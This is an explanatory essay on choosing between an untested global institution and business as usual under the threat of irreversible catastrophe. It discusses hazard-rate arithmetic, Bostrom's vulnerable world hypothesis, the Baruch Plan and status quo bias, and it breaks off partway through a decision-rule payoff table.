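# Choosing between an untested institution and business as usual when catastrophe would be irreversible

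## The choice and the argument for boldness

The choice between an untested institution and business as usual arises when people believe that some danger could permanently ruin civilization and that present governments and treaties may fail to contain it. Decision-makers can then carry on as before, reform existing institutions, or create one with no close precedent. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations have studied parts of this problem, usually with nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pandemics or advanced AI in mind.

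For nuclear war, business as usual means that the nuclear powers keep their arsenals and rely on deterrence and current treaties. Reform could mean giving the existing International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers of inspection. A third option, a world state that alone controls nuclear weapons, has no close precedent. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, recount James Burnham's 1947 argument that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire of this kind. An untested institution need not be so centralized. They also discuss the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who rejects the world state and proposes a regime in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the weapons.

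### Terms

Business as usual means continuing with present institutions and their ordinary rate of change. It has risks of its own, and arsenals and technologies keep changing in the meantime. An untested institution is a body or regime with powers or scope for which there is no close precedent, though being untested is a matter of degree. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants companies with shareholders all over the world to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and objects that a new international body would be "relatively untested" compared with the law of corporate property. The objection seems fair, but familiar institutions have been tested only under past conditions. Nobody has yet used corporate law to govern a technology of this kind, and Bostrom expects governance structures to come under great strain as AGI approaches.

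An irreversible catastrophe is a disaster from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or permanent tyranny. This is close to what the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction and any collapse of civilization or failed world from which humanity could not recover. He excludes even terrible dark ages if people could eventually recover from them. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability). The difference matters most for tyranny, because a regime with a one in a million chance of ever falling arguably leaves humanity's potential intact but destroys nearly all the expected value of the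 future.

Claims of irreversibility are easy to make and need support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that anyone who makes one must explain why the realistic routes to preservation or restoration would stay closed, and that severe disruption alone does not establish permanent loss. The paper splits the probability into parts, which in words come to this:

P(irreversible loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe) + P(irreversible loss without that catastrophe)

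A forecast of nuclear war or a terrible pandemic gives only the first factor. The last term covers endings without a sudden disaster, such as a slow slide into a despotism that nobody can remove. Some failures of a protective institution would therefore belong in the last term.

Dangers also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk (or step risk) comes from going through a change. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because unless we try to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The article calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk, because the danger arises only when the transition begins and does not generally grow with the time the transition takes. A new institution involves both kinds. Founding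 a world authority carries a transition risk while states hand over their weapons, and living under it afterwards carries a state risk, because the chance that somebody abuses its powers accumulates year after year.

### Two senses of "irreversible"

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) notes that all losses are trivially irreversible because time runs in one direction. He then distinguishes two more useful senses of the term. In one, an effect is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible, or extremely difficult on the relevant timescale, as with the clearing of an ancient rainforest. Irreversibility in this sense matters only when the loss is also serious, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions.

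The other interpretation comes from the economics of investment, where a decision is irreversible if investors spend money they cannot recover and so give up the chance to wait for better information. Refitting a factory can be irreversible in this sense without causing a catastrophe.

Extinction is irreversible because nobody could make up for the loss. Founding a powerful institution is at first irreversible only in the sense that it closes off later choices. States surrender powers, the new body acquires a staff and a budget, and abolishing it gets harder. Sunstein cites an opinion Stephen Breyer wrote as an appeals judge, in a dispute over an environmental assessment, that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one they have only started. Such a commitment becomes a permanent loss if the institution turns into a tyranny that nobody can remove, but a commitment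 that is hard to undo is not yet a catastrophe. Critics who call a proposed institution irreversible should say whether they mean that it would be hard to undo or that it would cause a permanent loss.

Business as usual can also close off choices. Sunstein discusses climate change, where emissions accumulate in the atmosphere while governments wait. But cutting emissions requires investment that cannot be recovered, and it may push countries towards nuclear power, which has irreversible harms of its own. He concludes that regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". So option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, does not by itself favour either side.

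### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

A motor insurer knows roughly how many customers will crash next year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this risk in the decision-theoretic sense, because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. It uses "uncertainty" when the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise, and "ignorance" when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Deep uncertainty here means that nobody can give well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces the term to Robert Lempert and colleagues, and lists other names for it, including "Knightian" and "radical" uncertainty, after the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes.

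Irreversible catastrophes fall under this heading almost by their nature. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord suggests that establishing a one percent chance takes perhaps a thousand trials, with ten or more occurrences. Humanity has no such record of its own extinction and could not learn from one. Ord therefore relies on what he calls evidential probabilities, judgements from the best available evidence, and admits that this approach risks overreaction. The same shortage of data affects the new institution, because there are no past world authorities whose failures anyone could count. The list of its possible outcomes is probably incomplete too, which puts it closer to ignorance. Decision theorists disagree about which rule suits such cases.

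### The argument for boldness

Ord's version of the argument is brief. Existential catastrophes allow no second chances, so people cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error and must build institutions that prevent even the first. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Business as usual carries a real risk of irreversible catastrophe.
2. A new institution would lower that risk.
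3. The institution's own risks are smaller than the reduction.
4. Therefore, decision-makers should create the institution.

Let *b* be the probability of irreversible catastrophe under business as usual, *n* the probability that the same dangers still cause one under the new institution, and *i* the probability that the institution itself causes one instead. Premise 1 is that *b* is more than negligible, premise 2 that *n* is smaller than *b*, and premise 3 that *i* is smaller than *b* − *n*. If the premises hold, all these catastrophes are about equally bad, and other harms and benefits are small by comparison, then the institution is better than business as usual.

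It does not follow that the institution is the best option, because the argument leaves out reform. A stronger version of an existing body might bring most of the reduction with much less danger of its own, and then the three premises would be true and the conclusion false. But if the body has limited powers, *n* may stay close to *b* even though *i* is low. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a commission to build scientific consensus on the risks of AI and an organization to set international standards for the most advanced models. According to the paper, reliable standards may be hard to establish if AI keeps advancing at its present rate, and states may lack the incentive to adopt them.

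The first premise is that carrying on is risky. Ord puts the probability of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six, which is a considered judgement rather than a measured frequency. He also describes the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962. The political officer agreed, and on the three other submarines in the group their consent would have been enough to launch. B-59 also needed the consent of the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard and refused. The episode is good evidence that safety has at times rested on luck. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the torpedo would have had to start a full nuclear war, and that war would have had to leave no survivors able to rebuild.

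*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe would be severe but not necessarily irreversible. The paper adds that existing regulation covers issues such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination piecemeal, and does not address AI as an existential threat.

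*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that business as usual will correct itself as a danger becomes plainer. In its economic model, a higher risk of extinction makes societies discount the future more heavily, which makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction. If the model is right, the same impatience would also make governments slow to found a new institution, so the result supports premise 1 better than it supports any hope of acting on the conclusion. The vulnerable world hypothesis supports the premise with a bolder claim, that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

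Premise 2 is that the new institution would reduce the risk of extinction. Jebari and Adler defend this premise for what they call a world system of governance, a set of global institutions that could settle disputes between states and command legitimacy. They expect it to make war between great powers less likely, end the arms races in which states neglect safety, and help states cooperate against shared threats. Their evidence on arms races includes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979.

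Jebari and Adler also answer the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that a world government would reduce the risk only modestly. He reasoned that the United States contains about 4 percent of humanity, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason to care about human survival. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes from changing how states interact and does not depend on rulers caring more. Their reply seems sound about the mechanism, but they acknowledge that the size of the reduction is difficult to predict, and premise 3 depends on it.

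The main objection to premise 2 is that the institution may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, and so leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Asteroid defence shows how this can happen. Jebari and Adler report Carl Sagan's argument that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction if the world lacked institutions able to foster trust. Sagan foresaw that danger, but an institution with no close precedent may have similar dangers that nobody has yet described, and listing its expected benefits more carefully does not remove them.

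**Premise 3: the institution's own risks.** The objection from concentration of power is that an institution strong enough to restrain every state may be strong enough to rule them, and a few people may take it over for their own ends. Ord himself describes a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and people have no way out, and counts it as an existential catastrophe. The institution could therefore cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

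Jebari and Adler consider objections about how much a world system would reduce extinction risk and whether it would be stable, timely and feasible, but none about tyranny. Yet their reply on stability requires the system to last for a very long time to keep extinction risk low, and whatever makes a good world government last could make a bad one last too. Deudney's separated authorities are one response to this problem, but some of those most worried about extinction regard it as unsolved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that racing to build far more capable AI is likely to go very wrong, and still lists how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism among the questions that need research.

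### Two incomplete replies

Opponents of a new institution often say that it is untested, and supporters that doing nothing is too dangerous. Both may be right, but neither point settles the choice. The objection that the institution is untested concerns *i*, and perhaps how little anyone knows about *n*. It counts against the institution only if *b* is small enough that the unknown danger outweighs the known one. People who reject the institution just because it is untested treat business as usual as though it carried no risk.

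"Doing nothing is too dangerous" is a claim about *b* alone. It can be true even if a proposed institution would be more dangerous still, and it doesn't settle which remedy to choose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that, for people now alive, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A deadly baseline can therefore be used to argue for building the technology as readily as for creating an institution to stop it.

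In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized policy analysts for comparing an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal norm. He called this the nirvana approach, and preferred to compare real institutional arrangements with one another (passage reproduced in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021, on the blog Conversable Economist). The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his further remark that this approach is especially prone to the fallacy that the grass is always greener elsewhere. His criticism applies most directly to supporters who compare present governments with a new institution that works as designed. Opponents make the opposite mistake when they compare a flawed new institution with an idealized present. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, adds that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm, and that removing the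 worst-case scenario sometimes creates more serious problems than it solves.

A full comparison starts with the risk of carrying on, then covers what each decision rule recommends and whether a precautionary principle favours either side. It next considers timing, then allows for unforeseen failure and concentrated power, and then turns to the design of limits and safeguards. All these steps are needed before judging a particular proposal, such as those of 2025 and 2026 for slowing or halting the development of superintelligence.

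## Estimate the risk of carrying on as before

The argument for boldness needs a value for *b*, the probability that business as usual ends in irreversible catastrophe. Forecasters usually express the risk of an event such as nuclear war as a hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate that looks negligible can add up to a large *b* over many years.

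### The arithmetic

Let *h* be the hazard rate, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. Therefore:

cumulative risk over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

At 0.1 percent a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. At 0.5 percent a year it is about 39 percent. Over a thousand years even the lower rate gives 63 percent. The formula can also convert a risk per century into an annual rate. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is about 0.18 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly.

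Hazards seldom stay constant. When they change, each year gets its own rate:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ)

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 25 years, reaching 0.8 percent in the last quarter of the century. The risk over the whole century is then about 31 percent, and nearly half of it falls in the last 25 years. Someone who measured the annual risk correctly in the first quarter but assumed it would stay the same would have forecast 9.5 percent. If the annual risk instead starts at 0.5 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the total never reaches 10 percent. The direction of the annual risk can therefore matter more than its present level, so an estimate of business as usual has to include the changes that present institutions would make anyway.

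A transition risk applies only once. If going through a change carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, and the steady risk is another 0.1 percent a year, the total risk over a century is 1 − 0.95 × 0.999^100, or about 14 percent.

The hazard must also be the hazard of something irreversible. If nuclear war has a chance of 0.5 percent a year, and one such war in ten would leave humanity unable to recover, the relevant rate is 0.05 percent and the risk over a century is about 5 percent, far below 39. (All these rates except the one derived from Ord are invented.)

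### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that the hazard will rise is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

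Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics would eventually have failed, since bright students would have worked out what the ban was meant to hide. Governments would have ended up confiscating glass and batteries while individuals destroyed one city after another.

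His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that almost everyone condemns.
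- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so readers who treat the probability that the hypothesis is true as an estimate of *b* will overestimate *b*. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, but he chose the lower threshold because he thinks a threat well short of extinction could justify drastic changes.

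He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people would use it even if they coordinated well | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution and study beforehand |
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | The glass-and-battery bomb | Preventive policing in every country |
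| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from an act that does slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement at home |

In Type 1, the easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. Type 2a catastrophes can happen without anyone being malicious. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, and strategists widely credit this with making the Cold War more stable. If missile submarines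 had been easy to track, each side might have felt forced to strike first. According to Bostrom, a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of Type 2a if a developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world, including stopping technological development and changing people's motives. He counts stopping all development as an existential catastrophe in itself, so it makes more sense to slow particular dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones. On motives, he estimates that halving the number of people who would use a technology destructively (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut the Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given technology.

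That leaves much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance, and Bostrom argues that a *general* ability to stabilize the world would require both. Policing alone does not stop states from attacking each other, and an agreement between states does not stop a lone attacker whom no government can detect. As an example of what extreme policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

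Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He concludes only that it gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, one that other considerations may outweigh, though critics often take him to be recommending them. The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people more conformist, and that a captured world government might end political progress. But he writes almost nothing about how heavily these dangers weigh, because he says people already know them well, and he declines to judge the overall balance. In practice he suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology laboratories and their suppliers. *Enlightenment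 Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, attacked his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a reader objected, the essay's author conceded that the wording was sloppy, but still thought the narrower claim wrong.

Bostrom's paper therefore makes half of the comparison. It supports premise 1 and part of premise 2 but barely addresses premise 3, which concerns the institution's own risks.

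### Objections and further remedies

The economist Robin Hanson objects to this omission in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson 2018). He agrees that scholars should look for unappreciated benefits of governance, but thinks they should look equally hard for unappreciated harms. He also doubts the common belief that small groups can do more and more damage, and has not seen a data series that shows such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who found no strong trend either. On one index of lethality per dollar, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

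This is a good objection to the claim that the Type 1 hazard has already risen. It is weaker against the hypothesis, which concerns some future level of technology and would be compatible with a flat trend until the day of the discovery. Cost may also be the wrong measure because, as a commenter under Hanson's post pointed out, thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.

Hanson also worries that bad cases make bad law. People can invent extreme, unlikely scenarios to support either more governance or less, and nobody has a good way to weigh one set against the other. Someone who pictures only the glass-and-battery bomb will predictably favour more governance, just as someone who pictures only the worst imaginable world government will favour less.

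The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, the claim that even under present conditions, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He thinks most technologists assume a friendly world without arguing for it. Neither hypothesis is testable in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies and an experiment that proved the world vulnerable would leave few survivors. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings; fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building regulations.

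Nielsen answers people who find black balls implausible by imagining a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once they understood the chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable even when all its inhabitants' experience suggests it is safe, but it is not evidence that our world is vulnerable.

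Nielsen suspects there are better solutions than Bostrom's, and doubts that the benefits of total surveillance would outweigh its harms. He suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic acts and leave people at least as free as they are now. Nobody has designed such a system, so the proposal is not yet a reason to lower any estimate of *b*.

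Contributors to *Global Policy*, which published Bostrom's paper, have since disagreed about it. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) treat the paper as the most dramatic sign that uncritically embracing security thinking may lead to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing of individuals. The astronomer Milan Ćirković calls this a misunderstanding in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replying that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. That is a fair reading of what Bostrom wrote, but governments may not behave that way, since they would be judging the size of the threat themselves.

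Ćirković adds two remedies. The first is to map the space of possible technologies, so that researchers can identify black balls while they are still in the urn. He answers the objection that this space is far too complex to map by pointing out that experts have often declared things impossible too soon, as when Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. He admits that such examples do not show that the problem can be solved. A map would also be dangerous. Nielsen observes that for some destructive technologies, knowing they are possible seems to be almost enough to bring them about, and a good map would show malicious people where to look.

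The other remedy is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. Ćirković fears that surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so creates a need for more surveillance. He names this radicalizing effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, stronger policing could raise the risk it was meant to lower. But his evidence comes mostly from a novel, and Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 percent of the Type 1 risk suggests a modest gain.

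### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People who resist a new institution may have good reasons, or they may prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable but cheaper service. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, about 60 percent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's service. Among those with unreliable service, 58 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable service. It seems unlikely that each group already happened to have the service that suited it.

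Part of the explanation may be loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. To states, giving up powers to a new authority looks like a loss, while the protection it might offer against catastrophe looks like a gain that never arrives.

The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias by asking someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. Someone who says yes believes the present value is a local optimum, where small moves in either direction make things worse. Few of a quantity's possible values are local optima, so they need to explain why the present value is one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

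Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, but it also works for institutions. For example, a diplomat might oppose raising the share of the world's nuclear sites that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may visit at short notice, because states would resent the intrusion. The same diplomat might oppose lowering it, because states would cheat. Both objections may be true, but they don't explain why the present share is the right one.

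The diplomat could answer in several ways. Renegotiating the agreements might cost more than the extra inspections are worth, which Bostrom and Ord call the argument from transition costs. Or a small increase might drive some states out of the system, so that the possible loss exceeds the possible gain. The diplomat could also say that negotiators adjusted the share over the years until it worked. This resembles the argument that evolution has already tuned some human trait, and it fails in the same way if conditions have changed since. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* goes further and argues that long-standing tendencies can be useful for reasons nobody has identified, so failing to give a reason does not prove a mistake. This point seems stronger for customs that have survived centuries of varied conditions than for rules about a technology from the 1940s.

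A second version, the double reversal test, takes account of transition costs. Suppose a new method of concealment threatens to halve the number of violations that inspectors detect, and states give inspectors just enough extra power to make up the difference. Years later the concealment method stops working, and detection rises above its old level. States could then remove the extra power, returning detection to that level, or keep it. Anyone who would grant the extra power and later keep it has, on the face of it, a reason to support stronger inspections today.

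Both tests support reform more than they support an untested world authority. Bostrom and Ord note that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. An institution with unprecedented powers may not lie on the same scale as the present arrangement. The tests can remove one bad reason for assuming that *b* is low, but they do not measure *b*. Bostrom and Ord also mention that supporters of a change may themselves be biased in favour of the new.

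### The Baruch Plan

People have made this kind of estimate before, and one case is old enough to check. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would have been an untested institution by any standard. It would have

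- controlled the world's uranium and thorium, and owned or managed every atomic activity that could threaten security;
- licensed and inspected all other atomic work;
- held the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognize cheating;
- spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

States that broke the rules would have faced swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to escape it. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working. Baruch saw that the Authority would also create a danger, because a country that seized one of its plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

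The plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading the consultants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, use the episode to show that radical schemes can become official policy when people are frightened enough, though the support may be tenuous or cynical. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and neither side changed its position. The commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *New York Herald Tribune*, reproduced in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*), but the plan had failed by early 1947.

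The veto was the most visible obstacle. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic" as soon as he finished speaking. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union would not give up its veto and complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, while the United States would not give up its bombs until adequate controls existed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the failure. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had itself lost hope. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that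 this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

Supporters of world control made some very confident predictions. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told the BBC in March 1947 that people must accept an entirely new political and military organization "within a few years" or expect a worldwide disaster. Papers Past's *Britain's Fate in Atomic War* records his view that allowing 20 years for preventive measures would be extremely optimistic. In December, The Spectator (1947) reported that he praised the Lilienthal report but insisted that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent atomic war. By 1950 he was predicting that the century would end in extinction, a collapse of civilization or a world government, unless something unforeseeable happened. UnHerd (2021) points out that none of the three has come about. His political forecast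 was better. According to *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, he predicted in an August 1945 article that the United States would not hand its atomic secrets to an international body.

Rivalry and partial reform followed instead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957 with much weaker powers, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and only nine states have them, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Russell and Baruch left this middle course out of their predictions. They compared world control with a business as usual that would never improve, but governments came to manage the bomb somewhat more safely than they had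 in 1946.

Rejecting the plan may still have done harm. Baruch had also warned that failure would make every man "the slave of Fear", and Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) concludes that he was right. Bostrom notes that eliminating most nuclear weapons would have substantially reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but that decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks that part of the obstacle is ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, which its nuclear weapons help to meet. If so, states may not disarm even if they see the danger more clearly.

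### What survival shows

The 80 years without a nuclear war since Baruch's speech do not show that the risk was always low. If the annual risk had been constant, the chance of getting through those years without a war would be 92 percent at a risk of 0.1 percent, 67 percent at 0.5 percent, 45 percent at 1 percent, and under 2 percent at 5 percent. A person who began in 1946 by thinking 0.1 and 0.5 percent equally likely should now put the probability of the lower rate at about 58 percent. That is only slightly above the original 50 percent, yet the chance of a nuclear war over the next century is about four times as high at the higher rate.

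Survival is much better evidence against very high estimates. If Russell thought disaster was 95 percent likely within 50 years without a world government (95 percent is my stand-in for near certainty), the annual risk was nearly 6 percent. At that rate, the chance of surviving until today was less than 1 percent.

Near misses are more informative because there have been more of them, but experts interpret them differently. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was very low throughout. If the chance of getting through the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to the end of the Cold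 War was even, the risk was about 1.6 percent a year, and 80 years without nuclear war don't rule out a risk that high.

Humanity's record of survival is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Anyone who looks at the record will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was, because extinction would have left nobody to look. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record for this reason. The problem is less serious for wars that would have left survivors, since the survivors could have counted them.

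We can also learn almost nothing from the record about technologies that nobody has built. Nielsen disputes the argument that any easy and catastrophic process would already have happened by chance. He says that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, and that people who understand the science go straight to the dangerous ones rather than searching at random.

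### Signs of a bad estimate

The most common mistake is to assume that carrying on as before has no risk, as when people reject an institution just because it is untested. Experts sometimes make this mistake too. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses this story to show how knowing familiar dangers well can mislead people about a new one.

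Assuming a constant risk is a harder mistake to notice, because the assumption comes with a number. The risk of nuclear war probably fell in the 1960s, once both sides could retaliate after a first strike. Bostrom reports that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten to undermine that ability to retaliate, especially for states with small arsenals. A rate measured in 1955 would have been wrong for 1975, and today's may be wrong for 2045. Anyone who extends a rate over a century should explain why they expect it to stay constant.

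If catastrophe seems nearly certain, almost any remedy looks acceptable. Suppose *b* is 95 percent and an institution would cut the original danger to 20 percent. The institution then passes the test of premise 3 even if it has a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If *b* is 10 percent and the institution would cut the danger to 2 percent, it has to keep its own risk below 8 percent. Someone who puts *b* near 100 percent should therefore be able to say why partial reforms will fail as well, and which events over the next ten years would show that the estimate was too high.

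A very small risk estimate can be wrong because of an error in the reasoning behind it. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Suppose that an analysis puts some risk at one in a billion, that one analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk in those cases averages one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

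## Work out what each decision rule recommends

Two people may agree that *b*, the risk of carrying on, is 20 percent and still disagree about what to do, because one wants the best result on average and the other wants to avoid the worst result. A decision rule is a way of choosing based on the possible outcomes and sometimes their probabilities. The main rules lead to different choices even in a very simple case.

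### An invented example

Suppose decision-makers can carry on as before, reform existing bodies or found a new institution. They do not know whether there is a hazard, meaning a catastrophe that will happen if they carry on as before. They also do not know whether the new institution would stay sound or suffer capture, meaning that people take it over and use its powers for their own ends. These two unknowns give four possible states of the world. The table scores each option in each state from 0 (extinction) to 100 (a flourishing civilization).

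| Option | No hazard, institution sound | No hazard, institution captured | Hazard, institution sound | Hazard, institution captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reform existing bodies | 98 | 98 | 20 | 20 |
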